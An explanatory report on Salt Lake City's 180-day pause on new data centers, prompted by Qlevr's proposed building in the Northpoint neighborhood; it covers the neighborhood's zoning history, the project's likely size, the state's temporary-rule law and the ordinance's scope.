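# Salt Lake City's 180-Day Pause on Data Centers

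## What the council decided and the background to it

On 17 November 2026 the Salt Lake City Council voted to bar new data centers from the city's manufacturing and business park districts for 180 days. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power supply and cooling they need. The vote was a response to a plan by Qlevr LLC, a Florida development company, to build one across the road from homes in Northpoint, a half-rural neighborhood at the city's northern edge. The press first reported the plan on 11 November, in The Salt Lake Tribune's *A new data center could land right next door to homes* (2026). City staff are to draft permanent rules during the pause, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A big Utah city bans data centers* (2026). The pause may not stop Qlevr's project, because an existing agreement could let it go ahead under the old zoning, as Stevens (2026)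 reported in *Salt Lake City approves temporary data center pause*.

### What a data center is

A data center holds racks of computers, called servers, that run day and night, storing data or doing calculations for people elsewhere. Provo City Code's *Data Center Overlay Zone*, a law in another Utah city, includes continuous operation in its definition of a data center and excludes cryptocurrency mines.

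Almost all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat, so the building needs cooling for as long as they run. The electricity usually comes from the public grid, and operators install emergency generators, usually diesel, to keep the data center running if the grid fails. They also run the generators for tests, so even a data center that never loses power emits some exhaust. Qlevr needs a state air-quality permit for its generators, and its application was among the public filings the Tribune used for its first report.

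A data center's size is usually measured by how many megawatts (millions of watts) of electricity it can draw at full capacity, rather than by floor area. An average American home draws a little more than a thousand watts, averaged over the year, so a five-megawatt data center draws roughly as much as four thousand homes. The Salt Lake Tribune gave five megawatts as the maximum for each of two other Qlevr projects, in Indiana and Minnesota, but had no figure for Northpoint. KSL's *Provo City Council denies zoning change for proposed data center* describes a proposal that would have started at five megawatts and might have grown to 50. Provo's council has treated 50 megawatts as its upper limit since April 2026. *Provo City Council approves amendment that will restrict large data centers* (Nielson, 2026) explains that the number comes from the local power agency, which requires any larger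 data center to generate its own power on site, something the council no longer permits.

Data center cooling often uses water. In one common design, some of the water evaporates and carries off heat, so the operator has to keep drawing more. Closed-loop cooling reuses the same water. The Provo developer, who proposed a closed loop, offered to stay under 4.38 million gallons a year, or 12,000 gallons a day. Provo city staff compared that to the water use of a car wash or a laundromat.

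### Zoning and permitted uses

A city council zones land by dividing it into districts, such as agricultural, business park and manufacturing, and adopting a table of the uses allowed in each. In Salt Lake City's tables, P marks a permitted use, which the owner has a right to build, and C marks a conditional use. Utah's Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman, in *Conditional Uses*, describes a conditional use as one whose unusual features or bad effects may not suit an area unless the city attaches conditions. It adds that the same use can be permitted in one district and conditional in another.

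A permitted use needs no council vote because the council in effect approved it when it adopted the table. City staff check the plans in each application against the written rules and issue a permit if the plans comply. No one at city hall can then consider whether the project is a good idea.

Salt Lake City permitted data centers well before the present dispute. A table for the manufacturing districts published by Salt Lake City (2022) marks "Data center" with a P, for permitted, and the business park district, which covers the Qlevr site, allowed them too. Mayor Erin Mendenhall said on the day of the vote that the city's rules "never contemplated these massive data centers". Because the code already covered data centers, her statement can be true only of massive ones. If the Northpoint building resembles Qlevr's other two, it will not be massive by industry standards.

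The difference between a permitted use and a rezone has had practical effects in Northpoint. When the developer Scannell began a large warehouse at about 2700 North on 2200 West, the neighborhood's main road, it did not have to present the project to the council or to the planning commission, which reviews zoning matters and advises the council. According to *2200 West Construction and Resources*, a Salt Lake City Council web page for residents, this was because the zoning at the time already allowed warehouses of that size.

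A landowner who wants to do something the zoning does not allow must ask the council to change it, and the council can attach conditions. In August 2026 Lone Peak Lofts, a builder of small industrial units, was asking for light industrial zoning on 9.64 acres of agricultural land near the same road. The planning commission had advised against the change in April, and the only concern was that the new zoning would permit data centers. Council members then agreed unanimously, in a straw poll, to rule them out on that site (Scholl, 2026, *Data centers won't be allowed on Northpoint land under rezone pitch*). The applicant had never planned to build one and did not object. Qlevr's site, a few blocks north, had business park zoning and needed no rezone, so the council could not set conditions in the same way.

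### Northpoint and its warehouses

Northpoint lies between Salt Lake City International Airport and the city's northern boundary, with Interstate 215 to the east and Great Salt Lake wetlands to the west. It is one of the last farming areas in the city. KSL's *Planning Northpoint area sparks heated debate* reported a few dozen homes there, many on 2200 West. City and county land are mixed together in the area. According to Salt Lake City's *Northpoint Small Area Plan* (2023), more than half of the property was still under county jurisdiction when the council took up the plan.

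The present conflict goes back to a plan from 2000 that allowed business parks in the area. A large piece of land west of 2200 West is zoned for business parks, while the homes and farms are mostly on the east side. Developers arrived when industrial land near the airport grew scarce. The leasing brochure *Scannell Logistics Campus* gives sizes for twelve buildings, some finished and some planned, which total about 3.7 million square feet. The largest is 587,500 square feet.

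Construction was the first problem for people living opposite the site. Denise Payne, whose house faces it, told the council in September 2023 that work on the million-square-foot project went on around the clock, seven days a week, and that she did not remember any advance notice, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City considers unique zoning measure*. Earlier that year, she had said the work was harder to bear than the airport and shook the houses daily. She told FOX 13 News, in *Salt Lake City Council considers a new plan for Northpoint*, that trucks parked and idled on her property. The night work was legal. Salt Lake City Council explained that the county health department had permitted concrete pours after dark, because daytime heat can weaken concrete, on condition that the company warn every residence within 800 feet two days ahead. The project also brought a sewer line up the road, and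 owners of city properties within 300 feet of it had to connect at their own expense.

The Salt Lake Tribune's *Is Salt Lake City prioritizing warehouses over farms, homes and habitat* (2023) found landowners divided over the warehouses, with some hoping to sell at industrial prices and others hoping to keep farming. OCC Industrial, which wanted to rezone 14 acres of pasture, argued that the city was short of industrial land and that airports are a natural place for industry because few people want to live beside one. Opponents replied that the state had already set aside some 16,000 acres nearby for an inland port, a freight and warehouse zone. More than 1,200 people, including two former mayors, signed a petition against industrial zoning in Northpoint. Environmental groups worried mainly about the lake and the millions of birds that use its shore, while residents worried mainly about noise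 and traffic, and the two concerns did not always call for the same remedy.

At the September 2023 briefing, Victoria Petro, who represents the area on the council, called the residents' situation a "literal hellscape" and blamed the city for failing to update the plan six years earlier. She said some of her constituents still carried scars from the airport's use of eminent domain, a government's power to take private land for public purposes.

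The council adopted a new Northpoint Small Area Plan on 14 November 2023, after a public hearing in March at which more than 60 people spoke, according to Salt Lake City Council's *Northpoint Small Area Plan*. A small area plan describes what a neighborhood should become and guides later zoning decisions. This one is based on the expectation that most of Northpoint will become industrial, and it is meant to soften that change. New buildings should stand at least 300 feet from wetlands and the Jordan River and 65 feet from existing homes. Building fronts along 2200 West should be no longer than 400 feet, or 250 feet on the residential side. City planners also replaced the business park category with light industrial on the map of future uses, as Tarbet (2023) told the council in *Northpoint Small Area Master Plan*. Until the city had written a new zoning district to match, any owner seeking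 a rezone in the residential part would have to sign a development agreement, a contract with the city that sets how the land may be used.

Two gaps remained that are relevant to the events of November 2026. The first was the land west of 2200 West, where the business park zoning stayed in force because changing a map of future uses does not change an owner's existing zoning. Petro acknowledged this at the time in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City approves a development plan*, saying that every remedy was a retroactive attempt to correct what the 2000 plan had allowed.

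The other gap was in the new Northpoint Light Industrial district, or M-1A. City planners drew it up in 2024, and Salt Lake City Planning Division's *Northpoint Light Industrial (M-1A) Zoning District* shows that it went to the planning commission that June. The district was meant to protect Northpoint from unsuitable industry, but by August 2026 it allowed data centers as of right, provided they had closed-loop cooling and kept within the city's water limits. The Salt Lake City Planning Division (2026) was also handling a request to apply M-1A to 80 vacant acres that the city had annexed in June 2025.

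### Why the reaction was quick

After that, Petro and her constituents had reason to find the Qlevr proposal familiar. It was for a large building opposite homes on 2200 West, on land already zoned for it, and it appeared to be part of the Scannell campus. News of the project again came late. Petro had not heard of it when the Tribune asked her about it on 6 November, although the city had had a building permit application since June, before the council's August straw poll on the land down the road.

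After the vote, Petro herself pointed to the warehouses that had gone up before the zoning rules caught up with them, and complained that the data center industry had been able "to run free without the input of the neighbors". KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments* quotes her as speaking of "trauma upon trauma". The Westside Coalition, a local nonprofit, praised the council's move. In 2023, one of its members had defended business park zoning, believing it would give the city more control over incoming companies.

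The warehouses are a good parallel for procedure but a weaker one for effects. Much of what residents described in 2023 was truck traffic, and a finished data center needs far fewer deliveries than a distribution warehouse. The parallel is closer for construction, since residents have already lived through a long building job across the road.

### Timeline

The council acted within a week of the first report. To do so, it had to add the item to its agenda the afternoon before the meeting, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City slips in last-minute proposal to temporarily ban data centers* (2026). By then, the permit applications had been on file for months in one case and weeks in the other.

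| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The city receives a building permit application for a data center at 2258 W. 2950 North | KSL |
| 25 August 2026 | In a straw poll, the council agrees to bar data centers from a 9.64-acre rezone nearby | Scholl |
| 30 September 2026 | Qlevr applies to the Utah Division of Air Quality for a permit to run emergency generators | KSL |
| 6 November 2026 | Petro tells a reporter that she has not heard of the project | The Salt Lake Tribune |
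| 11 November 2026 | The first press report appears | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 16 November 2026 | The council adds a temporary ban to the next day's agenda | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| 17 November 2026 | The council passes the pause | The Salt Lake Tribune |
| Mid-May 2027 | The pause expires (16 May, counting 180 days from the vote) | KSL |

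## The data center proposed in Northpoint

Most of what the public knows about the Northpoint project comes from two permit applications, one to the city and one to the state. Both give the address as 2258 W. 2950 North, but only the state application names Qlevr.

### The two permit applications

In June 2026, a San Francisco architect applied to the city for a commercial building permit for a one-story data center, according to KSL. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that the application lists a construction cost of at least $105 million.

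On 30 September, Qlevr applied to the Utah Division of Air Quality for a permit covering diesel emergency generators and their fuel tanks. Qlevr wrote that the data center would run on grid power. KSL described the details in the application as vague.

The applications almost certainly concern the same building, because two companies are unlikely to be planning separate data centers at one address. The price is further evidence, since Qlevr's proposal for Charlestown, Indiana, also has a stated cost of $105 million.

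Construction can't start without a building permit. City staff decide whether to issue it, and they have little discretion here because data centers were a permitted use on the site until the pause. City officials had not approved the permit when the Tribune published its first report on 11 November, and KSL mentioned no decision on it when the council voted six days later.

For the air permit, the Division of Air Quality decides only whether Qlevr may install and run the generators, not whether a data center should stand across the road from homes. Dungan Adams, an engineer at the division, told the Tribune that he had asked the applicant for more information and was waiting to review it. After that, the application must go through several reviews and a public comment period before the division can approve it. Residents will be able to comment on the generators during that period, but they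 will have no formal chance to comment on the building.

A refusal from the state would still be a serious obstacle to the whole project. Companies that rent space for their servers expect the power never to fail. Flexential's *Salt Lake City*, the web page of a data center already running downtown, advertises a 100 percent service guarantee on power. An operator would probably need generators to offer anything similar.

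### The site and its owner

The site is directly south of several homes, across 2200 West. Its link to the Scannell Logistics Campus is unconfirmed. Neither Scannell Properties nor JLL, the brokerage that markets the campus, replied when the Tribune asked about the land and its ownership.

Salt Lake County's records list the owner as AC II 2691 North 2200 West, LLC. The leasing brochure *Scannell Logistics Campus* has the same address, 2691 North 2200 West, on its cover, which is good evidence that the site is part of the campus, or was when the company was set up. The match is weaker evidence that Scannell owns the site today, since developers often bring in investors or sell lots, and the brochure marks one 30-acre lot as already sold. The owner is a Delaware company, and Delaware law makes it hard to find out who is behind such companies. The Tribune thought it was probably a holding company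 for this one piece of land, with another firm as its parent.

Petro told KSL before the vote that she would use whatever "soft power" she had to persuade the people in charge to back off harmful plans. She can contact Qlevr, but the landowner may also have a say, and the landowner's name can be traced only to a Delaware registration.

The campus's marketing mentioned data centers before anyone applied to build one there. The brochure, which JLL copyrighted in 2025, lists "Data Center Capable" among the campus's advantages, alongside its distance from the airport and the size of the local workforce. The phrase shows that the people selling the land saw data centers as possible buyers or tenants at least several months before the June application, though it does not amount to a plan and the brochure's site map shows no data center. The brochure also gives the zoning as business park, so a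 data center company reading it would have known that it needed no rezone.

The brochure describes a 434-acre development with about five million square feet of buildings planned or finished. The largest warehouse covers 1.1 million square feet, only part of which is for lease. The brochure also offers two lots, of 22.22 and 14.67 acres, where Scannell would construct a building to a client's order. Either lot would have room for a data center like the ones Qlevr has proposed elsewhere, but the brochure does not connect Qlevr to any particular lot.

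### Qlevr and its other projects

Qlevr has its headquarters in St. Petersburg, Florida. *Qlevr Data Centers*, an entry in the trade directory Data Center Map, describes it as a real estate business that develops, buys and manages data center property. A company of this kind usually rents out space and power, while its customers own the servers and decide what to run on them. No customers are publicly known, but if Qlevr works this way in Northpoint, their identity will matter as much as its own plans.

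The company did not answer the Tribune's questions about the project, and KSL's report on the pause includes no comment from it. Petro told KSL that the developer had made little information readily available. "That particular development is a thorn in my side," she said. Qlevr has disclosed more about two other projects, in Indiana and Minnesota, partly because it had to take both to a planning commission.

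Charlestown is a small city in Indiana, near Louisville, Kentucky. In May 2026, Qlevr proposed a 55,000-square-foot data center on 12 acres of an industrial park there, the Louisville television station WDRB reported. It would draw three megawatts. The city's plan commission approved it 4 to 3 in July, after nearly 90 minutes of public testimony, and the crowd booed. One resident asked why Qlevr had chosen a site next to a school. The commission had found that the project met the legal requirements for the area, so it could mainly influence the conditions of approval.

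Those fairly demanding conditions require Qlevr to finish an environmental study before it starts digging and to show that the data center will not put too much strain on the city's electricity and water systems. Qlevr must also test its cooling water before releasing any into the sewers, which suggests that even a closed loop needs draining occasionally. According to WDRB, the approval allows a single building with no later expansion, hidden behind an earth bank and a row of evergreens. Charlestown's mayor, Treva Hodges, said the city would stop the work and issue fines if bulldozers arrived before the study was done.

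The design for Inver Grove Heights, a suburb of Minneapolis and St. Paul, is almost the same size, about 54,000 square feet on 13.9 acres of industrial land beside a small airport, according to West St. Paul Reader's *Proposed Data Center for Inver Grove Heights* (2026). It would open at three megawatts and later grow to five. Filling the cooling loop would take about 70,000 gallons of water, and Qlevr told the city that it would need very little after that. A 23-foot wall with sound-absorbing panels would screen the generators. Qlevr described the project as "small, low-impact" and "designed to operate quietly".

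The Inver Grove Heights planning commission approved Qlevr's Minnesota project in April, six votes to three. Several members clearly opposed it but had no legal grounds to refuse a proposal that met the city code. When the city council then passed a one-year moratorium, Qlevr sued, arguing that it had "followed all applicable zoning rules to build a permitted data center", according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights data center project exempted from city moratorium* (2026). The council exempted the project in September. The lawsuit is the closest Qlevr has come to publicly stating its view of a pause imposed after it has applied, although the case concerns another state's law.

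### How large the Northpoint building might be

Neither the Tribune nor KSL reported a floor area or a power figure for Northpoint. The best available estimate comes from assuming that Qlevr would build there roughly what it has proposed elsewhere:

| Project | Floor area | Land | Power | Cooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlestown, Indiana | 55,000 sq ft | 12 acres | 3 MW | Closed loop | WDRB; The Salt Lake Tribune |
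| Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota | About 54,000 sq ft | 13.9 acres | 3 MW, later 5 MW | Closed loop | West St. Paul Reader |
| Northpoint (estimate) | About 55,000 sq ft | Unknown | 3 to 5 MW | Probably closed loop | Inferred from the other two |

WDRB's figure of three megawatts for Charlestown is lower than the Tribune's maximum of five. The lower figure is probably right for the building the plan commission approved, given the ban on expansion. Five megawatts is still a reasonable upper figure for Northpoint, because nobody has imposed a similar limit there.

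The matching construction cost is the strongest reason to trust the estimate. The developer proposed two nearly identical buildings in one year, then a third project with the same construction cost as the first, so it is probably reusing a design. Flexential's downtown data center also provides a rough check on the ratio of power to floor area. It has 2.65 megawatts for its servers in 44,550 square feet, and a 55,000-square-foot building with the same ratio would have about 3.3 megawatts.

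The estimate is uncertain. The application gives a minimum cost of $105 million, so the final cost could be higher. Construction prices differ between Indiana and Utah, and two earlier designs are a small sample. The Northpoint site may also have more room around it than the other two. The old business park zoning would have allowed a second building if Qlevr or the landowner wanted one later.

At three to five megawatts, the data center proposed in Northpoint would be small for the industry but ordinary for Utah. The state has 48 operating data centers with a combined capacity of more than 920 megawatts, according to *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026), a summary by the University of Utah's Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute. The ten largest account for 735 megawatts, which leaves an average of about five megawatts for each of the other 38. The seven data centers under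 construction in Utah are far larger, averaging about 370 megawatts.

At 55,000 square feet, the building would also be small beside its neighbors, with about a twentieth of the floor area of the largest Scannell warehouse. People living opposite would have more reason to object to its generators and cooling noise than to its size, and floor area is a poor predictor of either.

Water use would depend mainly on whether Qlevr chose a closed cooling loop again. The city caps the site at 200,000 gallons a day. The one-time fill for a loop like the Minnesota one would take about a third of that daily limit. A building that cooled its servers by evaporation could use much more over a year and still stay under the cap, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed cooling method.

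Nothing that Qlevr, the city or the state has made public shows whether the Northpoint data center would run artificial intelligence. Ground News' *Residents push back as developer shares more details about proposed data center* summarizes a local newspaper report that the developers told neighbors in Charlestown the data center there would not be used for AI, but that assurance covered only Charlestown. The Northpoint building would likely use three to five megawatts, which is far too little to train a leading AI model but enough to run finished models for customers, store medical records or host websites.

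### What the city might gain

The Tribune listed tax revenue and jobs among the project's unknowns. Both can be roughly estimated, and the estimate for jobs is more reliable.

Property tax would probably be the main benefit. Utah taxes commercial buildings on their full market value, without the discount it gives primary homes. Neither the Tribune nor KSL gave the tax rate for the site. If the county assessor valued the building at its construction cost of $105 million, a combined rate of 1 percent, for example, would bring in $1.05 million a year.

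The city government would receive only part of that sum. A Utah property tax bill combines separate charges from the school district, the county, the city and several smaller bodies, and schools usually get the largest share. The assessor might also value the building well above or below its construction cost, because few buyers want a building designed for servers and the price depends heavily on whether it has tenants.

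Taxes on equipment could add a good deal of revenue. Hodges expects Charlestown to collect nearly $2 million in business personal property tax, which applies to equipment, in the first year of Qlevr's data center there. She hopes to spend some of it on a nearby road. Her estimate depends on Indiana's tax rates and rules, so it can't be applied directly to Salt Lake City. But Utah also taxes business equipment, and data centers have a lot of it for their size. The revenue would fall as the servers lost value with age, then rise again when their owners replaced them.

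Sales tax on the servers is harder to predict because of a state exemption. According to Aligned Data Centers' marketing page, *Salt Lake City, UT*, qualified data center customers in Utah pay no sales tax on equipment that they use in their operations and that will last at least a year. Whether customers in a building of about 55,000 square feet would qualify depends on conditions in the state tax code that the page does not list. If they did, the city would lose its share of the sales tax each time they bought new servers. The exemption as Aligned describes it would not reduce the property tax.

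Qlevr has not said whether it would seek local tax breaks in Utah. It sought none in Charlestown, according to Data Center Map's *QLevr Charlestown*, and Hodges confirmed that the project there would receive no local incentives. Salt Lake City would have little reason to offer tax breaks to a project that its council has just tried to pause.

The data center would create few permanent jobs. WDRB reported that the Charlestown data center would start with eight to 12 full-time workers and have 20 once fully running, with average pay of $76,266 a year. A building of the same size in Northpoint would probably need about the same staff, with an annual payroll of around $1.5 million. That is about one job for every $5 million of construction cost. Construction would temporarily employ more people. Qlevr expected it to take 14 to 16 months in Charlestown, and people on 2200 West might have to live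 beside another building site for about as long.

The city would get some of these benefits without a data center. A warehouse on the same lot would also generate property tax, and a busy one would probably employ more than 20 people. Compared with a warehouse, Qlevr's project would likely bring the city more tax revenue but fewer jobs.

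## How the ordinance was passed and what it prohibits

The Salt Lake City Council passed the pause about a day after putting it on the agenda. Zoning changes in Utah cities normally take months because the council must first send them to its planning commission. The council used an exception in state law that allows it to adopt temporary land use regulations without the commission, usually for up to 180 days.

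### The state law on temporary zoning rules

Section 10-20-504 of the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) is the exception to the ordinary procedure for changing what a zoning district allows. Ordinarily, a council must submit the change to the planning commission, which gives public notice, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The council then considers the recommendation at a public meeting, where it can adopt, revise or reject it. The statute requires only one public hearing in this process, and the planning commission holds it, so a council that bypasses the commission also skips the required hearing.

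Section 10-20-504 gives a council two grounds for doing so. One is that the area is unregulated, which presumably means it has no zoning (land that a city has just annexed might qualify). Salt Lake City's manufacturing and business park districts have had detailed zoning for years, so the council had to rely on the other ground, a finding of "compelling, countervailing public interest". The section does not define that phrase, which in ordinary English means a public need strong enough to outweigh something else, presumably the owner's interest in building what the zoning allows. The council can make the finding without anyone else's agreement, although an owner could challenge it in court.

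After making the finding, a council can prohibit or regulate the construction, reconstruction or alteration of any building in all or part of the city. It can also block subdivision approvals, which owners need before they divide land into lots. The list does not include running a business in an existing building, so a council could probably not use the power to close a data center that was already operating.

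Under the section, a council can't use a temporary rule to impose impact fees, which cities charge developers toward roads, pipes and other public works, or any "other financial requirement on building or development". If Salt Lake City wants data centers to pay for a larger water main, for example, it will have to require that in the permanent rules.

The Utah Legislature changed the time limit from six months to 180 days in House Bill 406, *Land Use, Development, and Management Act Modifications* (2023). For a rule adopted on 17 November, the difference is one day. Lawmakers have since renumbered the code, but only a cross-reference in the section's text has changed since that bill.

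House Bill 406 also made a more important change by adding subsection (2)(b), which bars a council from applying a temporary rule to an application that a pending zoning change already blocks. Under the pending-ordinance exception, a city that has formally begun to change its zoning can hold later applications to the proposed rule, but the exception generally runs out after 180 days if the city has not passed the change. Suppose a city starts work in January on a ban on warehouses, and a developer applies to build one in February. If the ban has not passed by July, the city must process the application under the old rules. Without subsection (2)(b), the council could then pass a temporary ban and hold the developer off for another 180 days, which the subsection appears meant to prevent.

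It is less clear whether a council can pass a second temporary ban when the first one ends. The section neither provides for renewing a rule like Salt Lake City's nor forbids it. It provides for renewal only of a ban on building in the path of a planned highway, which a council can extend for up to two more 180-day periods if the state's Transportation Commission asks. A landowner could argue from this that the legislature chose not to allow renewals of other bans. A city could answer that nothing stops it from passing a new ordinance with a new finding. The landowner's argument is probably stronger, because a 180-day limit would mean little if a council could restart it at will.

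House Bill 406 gives the landowner's side some more support. One rather awkwardly drafted provision applies when a temporary rule has blocked the same type of application within the previous 12 months. Once 180 days have passed since the city began a zoning change, it must process the application without regard to that change. The provision does not mention a second temporary rule, but like subsection (2)(b), it appears intended to keep cities from adding one delay to another.

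### The agenda change and the vote

The council put the ordinance on its agenda on the afternoon of Monday 16 November, shortly before the deadline for a Tuesday evening vote. Utah governments must finalize an agenda 24 hours before a meeting. The agenda item included a draft of the ordinance and a motion sheet with suggested wording for the council's instructions to staff. By Tuesday morning, The Salt Lake Tribune had reported that members appeared ready to suspend their usual rules and pass the ban that night. The Tribune later reported that they did so by six votes to none, with one member absent and no public hearing.

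The public may have had some chance to speak, but had about a day's notice of the ordinance. In a letter published in The Salt Lake Tribune, *Salt Lake City’s six-month moratorium on data centers is a good start* (2026), resident Rick Morris wrote that he had spoken in support of the ban.

The complaint that the council rushed comes mainly from the press. The Tribune's headline on the morning of the vote said the city was slipping in a last-minute proposal, and KSL wrote that the city "quickly pushed through" the ordinance. Neither outlet quoted a landowner or business group objecting to the haste. The complaint has some merit, though, because one of the council's stated reasons for the ban was that data center projects should be subject to public input, and it sought very little public input on the ban itself.

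The usual argument for passing a ban quickly is that a delay gives developers time to avoid it. Utah cities generally judge an application by the rules in force when it was filed. If the council had announced a hearing on a data center ban several weeks ahead, developers with suitable sites would have known how long they had to apply under the old rules.

A recent change to the city's water rules shows how long the ordinary process could have taken. According to Salt Lake City's *City Council Transmittal* (2026), Mendenhall started that amendment on 31 March 2026. A 45-day comment period followed, and the planning commission held its hearing on 27 May, eight weeks after the start. The council did not pass the amendment until September. At the same pace, a data center ban begun on 17 November would have reached the planning commission in mid-January and the council in the spring. The longer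 process produced little debate about the water rules. The city received one written comment, and nobody spoke at the commission's hearing, though a hearing on data centers in Northpoint would surely have drawn more people.

This defense works well for developers who had not yet applied, but it is weaker for the project that prompted the vote, because the architect had applied for a building permit five months earlier. The city had also had several earlier chances to begin an ordinary amendment. The planning commission raised data centers as its only concern about a Northpoint rezone in April, and the council agreed with it in August. If the council had started changing the citywide rules then, the proposal could have reached a public hearing by late October. The council had a good reason to move quickly in November, but part of the urgency came from the city's own delay.

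The council had used the same power at least twice in the previous two years. Salt Lake City's *Adopted Zoning Amendments* lists a temporary regulation from February 2025 that the council made permanent that November. The water amendment also began as a temporary regulation, which the council adopted on 24 March 2026. KSL said that regulation might thwart an immigration detention center on the west side. The data center pause was therefore the second time in eight months that the council had responded to an unwelcome project with a temporary rule that covered much more than the project itself.

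Chris Wharton, who represents the Capitol Hill and Avenues neighborhoods near downtown on the council, gave another reason for acting. Salt Lake County had adopted its own data center moratorium in September, but Wharton pointed out that it covered only unincorporated land, which is outside any city. It did not apply to the part of Northpoint where Qlevr wants to build.

### The zoning rules before the vote

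Salt Lake City's zoning tables allowed data centers in only a few districts. The city's *Table of Permitted and Conditional Uses for Special Purpose Districts* covers 16 kinds of district, from business parks to airports and open space, and permits data centers in only one. That must be the business park district, since the council has now removed data centers from its allowed uses. In January 2022 the city had two manufacturing districts, M-1 and M-2, and its *Table of Permitted and Conditional Uses for Manufacturing Districts* (2022) permitted data centers in one of them.

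The only condition on data centers in either table was a limit on water. A new commercial or industrial use could not consume more than an annual average of 200,000 gallons of drinking water a day. Because the limit is an average, a data center with evaporative cooling could go well over 200,000 gallons on hot days if it used less in winter. The amendment that the council passed in September 2026 extended the limit to most other nonresidential uses, such as government buildings, but made little difference to data centers, which had faced the limit for years.

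In M-1A, the district created for Northpoint, a data center also had to use closed-loop cooling, Scholl reported in August. The business park land across the road did not have that requirement, but a developer did not need the council's approval in either place.

Neither table set a minimum distance between data centers and homes, although the city had such rules for other industries. In the manufacturing districts, a truck freight terminal or a slaughterhouse had to be at least 1,000 feet from any district zoned for single-family or two-family houses. A similar rule for data centers might not have helped the people on 2200 West, because it would have measured the distance from residential zoning, and at least one house on the road stood on land zoned for agriculture.

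In 2021, city planners revised the zoning code to make room for technology companies. Salt Lake City Planning Division's *Tech Lake City*, the web page for that project, noted that data centers "may use a lot of water to cool equipment", and the planners expected limits on cooling water to follow. The page has nothing comparable on electricity, generators or noise. The city had written a rule to address the effect on water, but it had written none for data centers on the other effects that now worry Northpoint residents, which gives some support to Mendenhall's remark that the rules never contemplated massive data centers.

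### What the ordinance prohibits

The ordinance removes data centers from the tables of allowed uses for manufacturing and business park districts. The city code prohibits any use missing from a district's table unless it fits a broader category that the table includes, so deleting an entry is normally enough to ban the use. The code counts M-1A as a manufacturing district, so the ban applies on both sides of 2200 West.

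| District | Data centers before the vote | Data centers during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Business park | Permitted within the water limit | Not allowed |
| M-1A (Northpoint Light Industrial) | Permitted within the water limit, with closed-loop cooling | Not allowed |
| M-1 and M-2 (the older manufacturing districts) | Permitted in one of the two as of 2022, within the water limit | Not allowed in either |

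KSL described the measure as a pause on all new data centers within city limits, while the Tribune named only the manufacturing and business park districts. The two accounts agree if no other district allowed data centers before the pause. The other 15 special purpose districts did not. The city has separate tables for its commercial and downtown districts, and neither outlet reported whether data centers can still be built there.

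Neither outlet reported a definition of a data center or a minimum size. The old tables made no distinction by size, so removing the entry would ban small data centers as well as huge ones. If the ordinance has no size threshold, it covers the three to five megawatts that Qlevr would probably build in Northpoint, even though the mayor complained about massive data centers.

The definition would matter most for buildings that only partly resemble a data center. A hospital or bank, for example, may have a server room for its own use. Zoning codes usually treat such a room as an accessory use, meaning one that serves the main activity on the property, and Salt Lake City's tables permit accessory uses in M-1, M-2 and all but one of the special purpose districts. A company could probably still add a server room to its offices. Logan, a city in northern Utah, passed a stricter temporary ban. It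 covers data centers "whether as a principal use or accessory use" and forbids city staff to accept applications for them.

Cryptocurrency mines are another difficult case, because they also consist of computers running day and night. State law bars cities from excluding a crypto mine that uses more than one megawatt from an industrial zone if it meets the other requirements for industrial use, and it makes no exception for temporary rules. If Salt Lake City's definition of a data center includes these mines, the ban on them in the manufacturing districts may be invalid. Provo avoided the problem by excluding them from its definition.

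A developer might also argue that a data center is still allowed under a different entry in the tables, "technology facility", which several districts allow. The definition that city planners proposed in 2021 includes businesses that use technology to maintain data, and the planners gave data centers as an example. Data centers' own entry used to take precedence because it was more specific, but that entry is gone. The argument would probably still fail because the council obviously intended to ban data centers, and it would certainly fail if the ordinance explicitly prohibits them.

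Existing data centers can almost certainly keep running. The Tribune and KSL both described a ban on new ones, and American zoning law generally lets a lawful use continue after the rules change. It is less clear whether existing data centers can expand. State law would have let the council prohibit alterations to existing buildings. Clearfield did so, and the Standard-Examiner's *Clearfield City Council passes data center moratorium* quotes that city's ban on the "physical expansion of an existing data center". Neither the Tribune nor KSL reported similar wording in Salt Lake City. Even without it, an operator might have trouble getting a permit to expand, because cities commonly restrict the growth of a use that their zoning no longer allows.

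The ban may also fail to stop Qlevr because of the existing agreement that Stevens reported and perhaps the June permit application.

### When the pause ends

The 180th day after the vote is Sunday, 16 May 2027. The city counted the same way for its temporary water rule, which it adopted on 24 March. It gave the rule's last day as 20 September, 180 days later (Salt Lake City Council, 2026).

The pause could end slightly later if the council counted the 180 days from the day the ordinance took effect, as Logan did for its ban. Neither the Tribune nor KSL gave an effective date for Salt Lake City's ordinance, but the city's draft of the permanent water ordinance was to take effect when first published. If the pause also took effect on publication, that probably happened within days of the vote, so the pause would still end in the second half of May.

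The council can lift the ban or replace it with permanent rules at any time before the end date. If it does neither, the ban expires without another vote, and data centers immediately become a permitted use again in the districts that allowed them before.

### The council's findings

The ordinance needed a finding of compelling, countervailing public interest, and the council based it on several grounds. The most detailed one concerns people living nearby. The council found that "a proposed data center" would harm them physically through "impaired air quality, significant adverse construction impacts, noise pollution and light pollution". The council also gave three more general reasons for the ban:

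- to protect the city's water resources
- to keep residents' electricity bills from rising
- to make data center projects subject to public input

The finding about physical harm refers to a single proposed data center and its neighbors, which suggests that the council had the Northpoint project in mind. However, the ban applies throughout the city, including to sites that may have no homes nearby. The reasons about water and electricity bills fit a citywide ban better, because a data center's effects on supply and prices would not depend much on its district.

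Morris's letter gives a longer list of the council's concerns, including heavy metals, water quality and wildlife, which the news reports do not include among the findings. After the vote, though, Petro said that the residents of Northpoint were her first priority and the migratory birds along the Great Salt Lake her second. Morris supported the ban for a different reason. He argued that a new state law had taken away the right of residents and cities to bring public nuisance suits against harmful data centers, leaving that power to the attorney general. If he is right about the law, residents have more reason to want strict rules before a data center opens, because it would be harder to get help from a court afterward.

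The council also told city staff what the permanent rules should address, including energy and water use and ways to reduce noise, heat and light. The harms that news reports list from the findings include air quality and construction, but not heat. The council's instructions do not name air quality or construction, but staff can still cover both because the council asked them to deal with "any other issues identified" during their work.

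## Whether the pause can stop the Northpoint project

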